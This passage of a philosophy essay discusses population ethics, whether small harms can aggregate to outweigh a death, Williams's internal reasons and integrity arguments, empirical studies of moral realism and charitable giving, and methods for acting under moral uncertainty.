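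Thornley's main example of a doubtful assumption is completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she has no preference even then, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Now suppose the planner prefers Z to A+ but has a gap between A and each of them. She might exchange Z for A, and then A for A+, leaving her with an option she likes less than Z. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She would then keep A.

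This rule never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as she has no circular ones, knows which offers are coming and can think ahead. Gustafsson doubts that it would be irrational to break such a rule once the earlier option has gone, but she only needs to be able to follow it. His money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to her. His argument against circular preferences doesn't assume it. She can therefore replace her circular preferences with gaps, but she can't use gaps in her preferences to justify keeping the circular ones.

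Leaving gaps in his ranking may be Alexander's best way to make his position coherent. If morality doesn't cover creating happy people, he can decline to rank A against A+ or Z, and keep A without contradicting himself. But then he can't say that A is better than Z, which was the point of his protest. He also can't say that A+ is better than A, although everyone in A would be better off in A+.

### Seeing what one's choices amount to

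Carlsmith thinks the best reason for an anti-realist to do ethics is to understand what she is doing with her life. Someone who follows her intuitions in each case may know what she will do next but, unlike a total utilitarian, not what all her choices promote together. Some of Carlsmith's friends have given up utilitarianism for the view that ethics is "a big mess". He sympathises, but thinks they have lost some self-knowledge in protecting themselves against extreme conclusions. People can also have a false picture of themselves. A man who declares that all men are equal but owns slaves does not treat people as he thinks he does. Pointing this out shows him what he would have to change, although it doesn't free anyone.

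In Carlsmith's longest example, a man is eating pork chops when a friend tells him about a dog whose owner beats it and keeps it in a crate too small to roll over in. He is horrified. He knows that farmers treat pigs much the same way, but that doesn't upset him. On reflection, he finds that he sympathises only with the animals his culture happens to favour. A realist could dismiss this pattern as a bias, but an anti-realist has to decide how to respond to it. He may go on eating pork, or he may think again about the dog and decide that he is moved by its suffering, which pigs share. He can then give up pork even if he never feels much for pigs, and Carlsmith thinks this choice would be part of what makes it true that he cares about them.

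This example doesn't depend on a preference for simple theories, so Zhao's objections don't apply to it. But it casts doubt on Zhao's suggestion that, without moral facts, moral philosophy may have to leave everything roughly as it is, because the man changed his life by asking what he already cared about. The same kind of reflection could lead someone to care about insects or digital minds, so anti-realism doesn't protect humans from having to share their resources with them. Still, a person can care about every small mind and compare their claims one by one instead of adding them up.

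Carlsmith admits that self-knowledge is only one value among others and competes for time with jogging or practising public speaking. Alexander can therefore reasonably decide that he has better things to do than work out a theory of population. He would be mistaken only if he thought he already had principles that satisfied all his intuitions.

If the planner does want to rank the three worlds, she can do so in six ways without ties, three of which keep two of her original preferences. The total view puts Z first, then A+, then A. The average view puts A first, then Z, then A+, and a lexical view puts A+ first, then A, then Z. All three rankings are coherent, so coherence gives her no reason to choose the total view over the other two. Once Carlsmith accepted that he could not keep all three preferences, none of the premises seemed obvious to him any longer, and he says he now likes one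 of them less, the premise that favours Z over A+.

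## Whether these views can move people to act

A person can have a coherent ranking of populations and still not act on it. She might ask why the total should matter to her, and even a good answer might leave her unmoved. Whether a view gives her a reason to act is a philosophical question, but experiments can test whether believing it changes what people do.

### Reasons and existing motives

In *Internal and external reasons*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a motive they already have, or one they could reach from their motives by thinking clearly. He called these internal reasons, as opposed to external reasons, which would apply to people whatever they cared about. Williams counted loyalties, projects and unselfish concerns as motives, so he did not think people have reason only to serve themselves. He also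 held that a desire based on a false belief gives no reason to act, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to drink from it.

Williams's main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams's argument against the family goes roughly like this:

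1. If something is a reason for Owen to join, it must be possible for him to join for that reason.
2. Nothing can explain what Owen does intentionally unless it motivates him.
3. An external reason is supposed to exist even if nothing motivates him, so it could affect what he does only if he came to believe in it.
4. To believe in it, he would have to believe that thinking rationally would make him want to join.
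5. Rational thinking has to start from the motives he already has. If they could lead him to want to join, his reason was internal all along. If they couldn't, the belief is false.

If Williams is right, a duty to maximise total welfare gives no reason to someone who doesn't care about totals and couldn't come to care about them by reflection. But by the same standard, someone who cares only about totals has no reason to rescue Jones from the transmitter room once enough people are watching the match. A defender of individual claims can't use this argument against utilitarians without also excusing everyone who is indifferent to individual claims. Each side can still call the other cruel or selfish. Williams thought such criticism sensible and objected only to the claim that an unmoved person must be irrational. He also left open whether "ought" implies having a reason, so his argument may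 not remove either duty.

The argument may excuse fewer people than it seems to. Most people feel some sympathy for strangers, and reflection might extend that sympathy, as it did for Carlsmith's pork-eater. Williams thought there was no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". If someone pities one suffering insect, there may be no definite answer about whether she has a reason to make large sacrifices for a billion of them.

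The best reply Williams considers is that a rational person has a general wish to do whatever there is reason to do. Owen would then want to join the army as soon as he believed he had a reason to. Williams answers that this doesn't explain what Owen would be believing. An externalist could say that Owen would believe that something counts in favour of joining, which isn't a belief about what he would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) entry describes feeling drawn to an action as a sign, though perhaps an imperfect one, that there is a reason for it. An externalist can accept this and still think that a stranger's agony gives everyone a reason to help, including people who feel nothing.

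This is plausible for agony, but the Wingraves could say the same about family honour, so externalists need some way to tell which supposed reasons are real. Even if they have one, it won't necessarily favour utilitarians or defenders of individual claims, because both can say their principle gives everybody a reason.

### Williams on integrity

Williams's other argument applies even to people who care about the general welfare. In his half of Smart and Williams's book, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare, is offered a job researching it. His family needs the money, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with fewer scruples. In another case, soldiers in South America are about to shoot twenty captives, but will free the other nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. A utilitarian would tell George to take the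 job and Jim to shoot.

Utilitarians can count how bad George would feel about betraying his convictions. Williams replies that if taking the job is best apart from those feelings, the feelings are irrational by utilitarian standards, so a strict utilitarian should arguably give them no weight. He also thinks counting them misses the point, because George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. If he must give this up whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian sum, his decisions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this "an attack on his integrity".

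A utilitarian can agree that people need commitments. Williams points out that happiness usually comes from caring about something else, so if everyone cared only about maximising happiness, there would be little of it. But on this reasoning George may keep his commitment only as long as that does the most good, which it rarely would with 10¹⁵ small minds to consider.

The objection is persuasive about how much utilitarianism requires, but it doesn't provide a rule for when to refuse. Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim. His objection also applies to non-aggregative views. Suppose George could save one person's life by taking the job and slowing the research. George would lose less by taking the job than that person would lose if he refused, so a rule that compares claims in pairs would also require him to take it. And if a woman has built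 her life around maximising total welfare, a duty to rescue Jones even when this makes a huge audience worse off would attack her integrity in the same way.

### Whether believing in moral facts makes people generous

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Motivation* (2006) observes that moral judgements typically motivate people at least to some degree. They might motivate people more if they seemed to state facts. Young and Durwin tested this in *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2012). Near subway stations in Boston, Durwin asked 138 passers-by to donate to a children's charity. Before requesting a donation, he asked 46 of them whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong, wherever in the world you come from, and 45 others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. He asked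 the remaining 47 neither question. Nearly everyone agreed with the statement they heard, but people who heard the first were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups.

Young and Durwin then asked people online how much they would consider giving to a charity of their choice, up to $20. The 191 people in the analysis gave these answers:

| Opening question | Average gift | Would give something |
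|---|---|---|
| Are some things right or wrong everywhere? | $9.86 | 80% |
| Must each person discover their own moral truths? | $7.32 | 90% |
| Are online studies beneficial? | $6.17 | 90% |

The first group's average was higher largely because more of them offered the full $20. They were no more likely to give something. A smaller share of them did, but that difference may be due to chance.

These results are suggestive but not secure. Durwin knew the hypothesis when he collected the donations, and he assigned the questions in sequence instead of at random. Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with canvassers who did not know the hypothesis, but no other team seems to have published a direct replication. *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?* reports that large replications of four similar experiments, which used reminders of money, found almost no effect.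 A direct question about morality is less subtle than those reminders, so the failures don't refute Young and Durwin, but they are a reason for caution about two fairly small studies.

Even if the results hold up, they are not evidence that denying moral facts makes people less generous than usual, because people who heard the anti-realist statement gave about as much as the control group in both experiments. If hearing the case for realism does make people give more, that doesn't show realism is true, since fear of divine punishment might also raise donations whether or not there is a God.

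### Giving to twenty children or two hundred

To maximise total welfare, people have to care about how many others they can help. Many respond only weakly to numbers, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the last of five studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024), 2,000 people imagined that a kindergarten was collecting money for Christmas presents for children from poor families. Some read that there were 20 children and others that there were 200. Half of the participants first had to say what they would give to one child, or to five, a technique known as unit asking.

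| Questions | Average for 20 children | Average for 200 children |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group only | $38.94 | $74.98 |
| One or five children first, then whole group | $62.92 | $203.67 |

All the gifts were hypothetical. Without the extra question, people offered less than twice as much money for ten times as many children, and the increase was not statistically significant. The average gift per child fell from $1.95 to $0.37. Unit asking made people more sensitive to the number of children, though $203.67 is a rough estimate because a few people named very large sums.

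Psychologists have also made the stronger claim that people care less about several victims than about one. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, suggested that compassion may start to decline with the second person in danger. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no evidence that the number of victims changed people's emotions or their readiness to help. A later study of over 1,100 people, *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, found more compassion for a group of children than for one. In Moche and colleagues' other studies, photographs and personal stories often strengthened people's feelings but did not increase how much they gave. So concern seems to grow too slowly with the number of victims to suit a utilitarian, but it doesn't generally shrink.

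A utilitarian may see this as a defect that people would want to correct. Unit asking seems to support her, because people give more to large groups once they have thought about a smaller number. But the first answer may simply influence the second. People who first considered five children then offered the whole group an average of $174, compared with $93 from people who first considered one, although the groups were no larger. It is hard to say which figure reflects what people really value.

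People may also give to do their share, or because they have only about $75 to spare, and neither is a reason to give ten times as much to help ten times as many children. Scope insensitivity therefore doesn't show that people reject adding up welfare. It isn't evidence for limited aggregation either, because every child in the example has the same claim, so helping 200 of them is also ten times as important as helping 20 under that view.

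### Surveys about small and large harms

Surveys of trade-offs between different harms are better evidence of what people think about aggregation. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, asked British adults to choose between a health programme that would cure 100 people of a fatal disorder and one that would cure people of either paraplegia or a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. Of the 389 people in the analysis, 71 per cent said that no number of cures for the nail disease should take priority over saving the lives, but only 13 per cent said the same about paraplegia.

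In *Partial Aggregation: What the People Think*, Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff asked Americans to compare four conditions: fatal appendicitis, constant and often severe headaches, a damaged knee, and a small cyst that hurts mildly once a month. Of the 77 people whose answers they kept, 94 per cent thought no number of cysts could outweigh ten deaths.

The table compares these surveys with two earlier ones. The percentages for the earlier two are estimates from Voorhoeve (2018), *Balancing small against large burdens*. "Sometimes" means that people let large numbers outweigh a greater harm in some comparisons but not others.

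| Survey | Sample | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues (1996) | 42 students | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| Damschroder and colleagues (2007) | 827 Americans | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 389 Britons | 12% | 33% | 12% |
| Kneer and Viehoff | 77 Americans | 3% | 58% | 39% |

The percentages vary so much partly because the questions differed. Ubel and colleagues asked how many cures would produce the same benefit as saving ten lives. Someone could give a number and still think it wrong to let the ten die. The mildest condition in Damschroder and colleagues' survey was a paralysed foot, which is serious enough that many supporters of limited aggregation would count it. Kneer and Viehoff's respondents were unusually unwilling to make trade-offs, and 68 per cent of them said that no number of people with constant headaches could outweigh ten deaths.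 Some may therefore have been refusing to answer a question they found unpleasant. Across the studies, people were consistently more likely to reject a trade-off when the gap between the two harms was larger.

In Luptakova and Voorhoeve's survey, 44 per cent of people gave answers that didn't match full aggregation, limited aggregation or absolute priority for the worst off. This was usually because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of the fatal disorder and curing 100 of paraplegia, although they had rated the disorder as worse. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some of them may think, like Taurek, that a decision-maker may side with anyone who could permissibly save themselves first.

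Voorhoeve discusses two explanations of why people refuse to let minor harms outweigh a death. One is that people have a poor feeling for large numbers. Each extra headache seems to matter less than the one before, so even an enormous number never seems as bad as a death. Voorhoeve objects that our untrained sense of number is roughly logarithmic, and logarithms have no upper limit. This is correct but may not matter in practice. If the felt importance of preventing n headaches is 5 × log₁₀(n), and that of preventing a death is 100, it would take 10²⁰ headaches to match the death, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Someone with such feelings might well say that no number of headaches could outweigh a death.

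The other explanation is more favourable to the people who refuse. We sympathise with others by imagining ourselves in their place, and we can do this for only one person at a time. If people judge conflicts this way, they may be following something like Voorhoeve's test of relevance, which depends on what each person could permissibly put first.

Kneer and Viehoff looked for such a connection by asking 138 people whether enough severed fingers could outweigh one life, and then how much they would be obliged to sacrifice to save someone from a burning building. If Voorhoeve's test describes how people think, those who believe they may keep a finger rather than save a life should let fingers count against a life. Of the people who said that no number of fingers could outweigh a life, 41 per cent thought they had no duty to give up even one finger, compared with 60 per cent of those who said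 that enough fingers could. The difference is in the direction that Voorhoeve's explanation predicts, but a large minority of the first group made two judgements that conflict under his test. This weakens his account of how people reason, although the test could still be right about which claims ought to count.

His other proposed experiment would distinguish the two explanations better, because it would test for the circular choices that limited aggregation allows, as in his example of death, paraplegia and lost fingers. Someone who merely has a poor feeling for numbers would not make such choices. Luptakova and Voorhoeve couldn't detect the pattern in their survey because they didn't ask people to choose between curing paraplegia and curing the nail disease.

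A separate experiment by Kneer and Viehoff supports Kamm's view that a sore throat shouldn't break a tie between two lives. The 109 participants considered a traveller who could save only one of two snakebite victims. Saving one of them would also let her cure a bystander's mild headache, but 55 per cent still wanted her to toss a coin. If the bystander would otherwise have weekly headaches for life, only 22 per cent still wanted the toss.

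### What each view demands of people

Accepting the duty to maximise requires the largest change in how people feel and act. *Factors impacting effective altruism* cites a review finding that donors tend to favour nearby people over distant ones, humans over animals, and the present generation over future ones. A committed maximiser could act despite her own feelings, for instance by giving a fixed share of her income to whichever charity does the most good. Governments can't ignore public opinion so easily, and only 12 per cent of Luptakova and Voorhoeve's respondents fully agreed with the aggregative principles that health services usually follow.

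Utilitarians could respond by asking less of the public than they themselves think is right. Smart thought they should praise and blame people according to the effects of doing so, not according to whether those people acted rightly. Williams objects that blame works partly because people think it is deserved. If everyone knew that utilitarians used blame for its effects, it would lose some of its power, so utilitarians would have to hide what they were doing.

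Limited aggregation fits many people's refusal to let minor harms outweigh a death, but it requires people to respond to numbers better than most donors do. A purely non-aggregative view avoids much of this demand but has far less support, since most people in Luptakova and Voorhoeve's survey did not think saving lives should take priority over curing any number of cases of paraplegia.

Young and Durwin's results suggest that becoming an anti-realist would reduce a person's motivation only a little. A firm belief in moral facts might help people live up to their principles, whatever those principles are. Some researchers Young and Durwin cite think that moral realism helps motivate suicide bombers. Realism could make a utilitarian more determined to act, and could do the same for someone who thinks we shouldn't add up different people's claims.

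Of these views, rejecting universalisability is the easiest for an agent to act on, since she can act on what she already cares about. But she may respond less to appeals from strangers. Asking people in Boston whether some things are right or wrong for people everywhere raised donations, and Young and Durwin suggest that thinking of morality as shared may make people feel more connected to others. An expressivist like Hare could answer yes to that question because he universalises his judgements, but someone who makes moral judgements only about herself could not.

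## Acting when unsure which view is right

Few people who have thought about these views are certain of any of them. Someone may be almost sure that small claims never add up to outweigh a large one, but allow a small chance that the total view is right. One proposal is that she should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. People lock their bicycles even though a theft on any given day is unlikely, because losing a bicycle is much worse than turning a key. On this proposal, she should likewise consider how likely each moral theory is and how much is at stake if it is true.

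Let cᵢ be her credence in theory i, meaning her degree of belief in it from 0 to 1, and let Vᵢ(X) be the value of option X on that theory. The expected moral value of X is then

EMV(X) = Σ cᵢVᵢ(X), over every theory i,

and she should choose the option for which it is highest.

Suppose an agent must decide whether to rescue Jones from the transmitter room now or wait until the match ends, while a hundred million people are watching. On the total view, the viewers' small losses add up to about a million units in favour of waiting. She has a credence of 1 per cent in the total view and 99 per cent in a claim-based view on which an immediate rescue is better by 100 units. If she weights the stakes on each view by her credence in it, the case for waiting comes to 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and the case for the rescue to 0.99 × 100 = 99. This method therefore requires her to leave Jones there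 until the match ends, even though she is almost certain that she ought to rescue him now.

### Why large populations favour the total view

Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that such results are common when populations are large. Their simplest case adds one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose the average is 10 and the new person would be at 5. On the total view, adding this person makes things better by 5, however many people already exist. On the average view, it makes them worse by 5/(N + 1), where N is the existing population. An agent with 1 per cent credence in the total view and 99 per cent in the average view should therefore add the person once N reaches about a hundred. Multiplying all the average view's values by a million raises that number only to about 99 million.

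In Tarsney and Thomas's convergence result, the average view comes to rank options as an additive view would. Here its ranking stays the same, but so little is at stake according to that view that it stops affecting the choice.

Greaves and Ord also give an example with realistic numbers. Suppose humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion new people per century. Suppose also that present people could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each gave up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare. This would add 7 × 10¹³ × 10⁻⁵ = 7 × 10⁸ future lives in expectation, while the welfare given up would equal that of seven million lives. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a view that counts only people who already exist. The agent should therefore make the sacrifice unless she thinks the total view is less than about a hundredth as likely as its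 rival. When Greaves and Ord consider settling 100,000 other planets, the ratio of gain to loss is a hundred million.

The total view does not always determine what an unsure agent should do. Value also grows without limit on critical-level views as people are added. An agent with some credence in several such views should act as if she held one view with their credence-weighted average critical level. Suppose she has 1 per cent credence in the total view (critical level 0) and 0.1 per cent in a view with a critical level of 1. Her effective critical level is 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09, so each new mind with welfare of 0.01 counts as a loss, and she should not create any. But this also commits her to the main fault of critical-level views, that enough slightly good lives can be worse than many lives of torment. It also gives humans no protection from small minds that already exist, because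 the critical level then cancels out of the comparison.

Greaves and Ord's result concerns only which outcomes are better. Someone can accept it and still believe that she must rescue Jones, even if she thinks waiting has the better outcome. She faces a problem only if she applies the same method to her uncertainty about duties, as in the calculation above.

### Whether the units match

That calculation also depends on a unit of value meaning the same on both theories. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem by comparing four people at welfare level 50 with sixteen people at 25. The larger population's total is 200 higher and its average is 25 lower, so an agent with equal credence in the total and average views seems to have reason to prefer it, by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But the average view ranks populations in the same way if we write its values as 50 million and 25 million, and the smaller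 population then comes out far ahead.

Sometimes two theories overlap enough for us to compare their stakes. The extinction estimate assumed that improving an existing person's life has the same value on both views, which seems natural because they disagree only about who else counts. Another method is to rescale each theory so that its best and worst options are equally far apart. If we do this for the choice about Jones alone, the rescue scores 0.99 and the alternative 0.01. But with only two options, this method always favours the one more likely to be right, whatever the stakes. If we consider all possible options instead, we can't rescale the total view, because it has no best option.

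MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, compare value to mass. Everything in the universe could conceivably have been twice as massive, and they think it also makes sense to suppose that two theories agree on every ranking although everything matters twice as much on one of them. If so, degrees of value can serve as a common scale for comparing theories. But it is hard to know where a theory belongs on the scale. Suppose someone used to give her relatives' welfare ten times the weight of strangers' and now gives everyone's the same weight. She has to decide whether the weight of strangers' welfare has risen to ten or the weight of her relatives' has fallen to one. A hundred million strangers watching football would count for ten million units in the first case and one million in the second. The account also relies on moral realism, so anti-realists can't use it.

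Claim-based views are especially hard to fit into the sum. A non-aggregative duty to rescue Jones holds however many people are watching, but if we give the duty a finite value, a large enough audience will outweigh it. If we give it infinite value, even someone who is 99 per cent sure of the total view must rescue him. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss the same problem for an absolute ban on lying. They suggest that such a theory may rank options without implying how much worse one is than another, and that a voting rule could combine such rankings.

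Limited aggregation may not provide even a ranking. Voorhoeve's choices between death, paraplegia and lost fingers are circular, so no three numbers can represent them, because each would have to be greater than the next and the last greater than the first. We could assign new numbers for each set of options, but then the stakes would depend on what else the agent could do. Greaves and Ord leave out theories with circular or incomplete rankings, so their result doesn't cover someone whose remaining credence is in a view like Voorhoeve's.

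### Very small credences

As the number of minds affected grows, a smaller credence in the total view is enough to decide the choice. If 10¹⁵ small minds would each lose 0.01 units from Jones's rescue, a credence of one in a hundred billion would balance the 100 units on the other side.

Greaves and Ord compare such cases to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to repay you with any amount of utility you name. However unlikely this is, a large enough promise gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. They agree that something has gone wrong, but they think it justifies only a limited change to expected value theory, which still explains why it is sensible to insure a home against an unlikely fire. They also think that nobody who knows the arguments should have a credence much below 1 per cent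 in the total view. If they are right, a rule that ignores tiny probabilities will not help Jones, because a credence of around 1 per cent is too high for the rule to apply.

The method leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion for agents with any nonzero credence in the total view, unless critical-level views prevent this. Greaves and Ord consider this a much better reason to modify the method, and they don't think rejecting it altogether is unreasonable.

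### Betting on moral realism

A similar argument applies to an anti-realist. Suppose she is 99.9 per cent sure that all options are equally good. That view adds the same amount to the value of every option, so her choice should depend entirely on the remaining 0.1 per cent. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, concludes that when deciding how to act, we should set aside theories on which nothing matters, however probable they are. So if she believes that nothing matters unless moral realism is true, she should act as though it is true. If she also thinks that the total view is the most likely theory given realism, she again has to maximise total welfare, although she thinks there is probably no such duty.

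MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, replies that Ross relies on a principle that conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. Nihilism also differs from the theory that all options are equally good, because under nihilism an option has no value, not even zero. We can't calculate an average when an entry is missing, so any credence in nihilism might leave every option without an expected value.

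Incomparability can spread in the same way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine an agent who can either save a hundred lives or prevent someone else's headache. She is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, but has 0.01 per cent credence in a view on which we can't compare one person's welfare with another's. That view is consistent with assigning any values to the two options, even a trillion to preventing the headache, so neither option seems better. They answer that we should first rescale both theories so that their values vary equally, after which saving the lives is clearly better. It is less clear how this would help with nihilism, which has no values to rescale.

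Carlsmith attacks the bet itself in *Against the normative realist's wager*. He imagines an angel who offers you a hundred dollars if there are moral facts that are independent of our minds and can't be reduced to natural facts. If there are none, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Suppose you give such facts a 1 per cent chance and are sure that nothing matters without them. By the bet's reasoning, you should accept, because your expected gain is a dollar and the burning would happen only if nothing mattered.

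Carlsmith thinks people who make this bet are too confident that nothing could matter in a purely natural world. But moderate credences also have strange results. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that these moral facts exist, a 1 per cent chance that things matter without them, and an 89 per cent chance that nihilism is true. She should then prefer saving one life if the facts exist (a 10 per cent chance) to saving nine if they don't (a 90 per cent chance), since the nine lives matter only in the 1 per cent case.

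His other objection is that nihilism does not require indifference. If there are no facts about what anyone should do, it isn't a fact that people should stop caring whether children burn. Carlsmith imagines a court that hears a representative of each metaethical view but asks only whether we should take the deal. The nihilist can't say that we shouldn't, although she would do almost anything to stop it, so the court ignores her. A defender of the wager could reply that decisions are about what we should do and that mere wants have no authority, but an anti-realist doesn't think her wants need authority before she can act on them.

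This seems a good reason to reject the wager in its extreme form. An anti-realist who wants to protect ten billion humans doesn't have to ignore that desire just because the total view might be true. But if she combines her concern for humans and the total view's moral value in one sum, she needs to decide how many units of moral value that concern is worth, and there is no obvious way to do so.

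### Favourite theories and bargains

An agent who acts on her most likely theory avoids these sums and rescues Jones. Greaves and Ord object that if she has only 10 per cent credence in that theory, she may choose an option that she is 90 per cent sure is much worse. The result also depends on how we count theories. Suppose her 99 per cent credence in claim-based views is split evenly among 110 versions that differ slightly about which claims are relevant. Each version then has a credence of 0.9 per cent, so the total view, at 1 per cent, becomes her most likely theory, and by this rule she ought to leave Jones where he is.

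Bargaining is another alternative. The agent imagines a parliament whose delegates represent moral theories in proportion to her credences, and does what they would agree to. If Jones's rescue is the only issue, 99 delegates outvote one and she rescues him. But suppose she also faces a second decision, and a lottery settles each decision if the delegates can't agree, with each theory's chance of winning equal to her credence in it. The total view's delegate has 1,000 units at stake in the second decision, and the claim-based delegates have 20,000. He offers to give up his 1 per cent chance of deciding it if they let him decide about Jones. They would gain 1 per cent of 20,000, or 200, and lose 99 per cent of 100, or 99. He would gain 990,000 and lose 10, so everyone accepts and Jones has to wait.

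Each delegate compares only their own gains and losses, so the theories need no common unit. Bargaining also limits the influence of tiny credences, because a delegate with a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance in the other decision has almost nothing to offer. A delegate with a 1 per cent chance could still get the others to give up Jones's rescue, unless they refuse to trade it for anything.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes that an agent should ask how much she would desire an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the option has on that theory. If she would want to wait only ten times as much on the total view as she would want to rescue Jones on the claim-based view, the rescue scores higher, by 0.99 to 0.1. A utilitarian may object that someone who cared so little about a million units would not be taking the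 total view seriously. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, think the usual methods demand too much. They hold that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility given permissible preferences.

### Doubt without moral beliefs

Most of these methods start from credences in moral theories, but expressivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that they therefore can't explain moral uncertainty. A moral judgement can vary in certitude (how confident the person is), importance (how good or bad they judge something to be) and robustness (how stable the judgement is over time). Desires seem to vary only in strength and stability. Stability can represent robustness, but strength can't represent both certitude and importance. Someone who has 1 per cent credence that a million units are at stake combines very low certitude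 with very high importance, and a single desire seems unable to express both.

Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, answers that desires have another feature, ambivalence. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured positive and negative attitudes separately, because people can want something and also want to avoid it. Makins suggests that moral doubt is this kind of ambivalence, which grows as the conflicting reasons become stronger and more evenly balanced. People may be more ambivalent about a polite lie than about murder, even though they consider murder much more important. Studies of diet, smoking and drug use have found that ambivalent people are less likely to act on their attitudes, as one would expect of people in doubt.

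This convincingly describes someone like Sartre's student, who felt torn between his mother and the Free French, but it is less convincing for a person who wonders whether oysters have any moral claims and feels no pull either way. Zhao also doubts that degrees of ambivalence would obey the laws of probability, and if they don't, they aren't suitable for multiplying by a million units. Makins accepts that his account may not cover people who assign credences to whole moral theories, but he thinks hardly anyone except a few moral philosophers does this.

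Lenman's version of expressivism does supply credences. According to MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, he thinks a person who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. Her certitude is how likely she thinks this is, and importance is how strongly her improved self would disapprove. She could then calculate expected values much as a realist does. But she would have to guess whether her improved self would care a million times as much about a million units as about one.

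If moral doubt is only ambivalence, the agent outside the transmitter room has a strong desire to help Jones and a weaker one to spare the viewers. The viewers' total loss affects her decision only as much as she already cares about it. Most people's concern seems to grow much more slowly than the number of people affected, so she would probably rescue Jones. A person whose concern grew in proportion to that number would leave him there once the audience was large enough.
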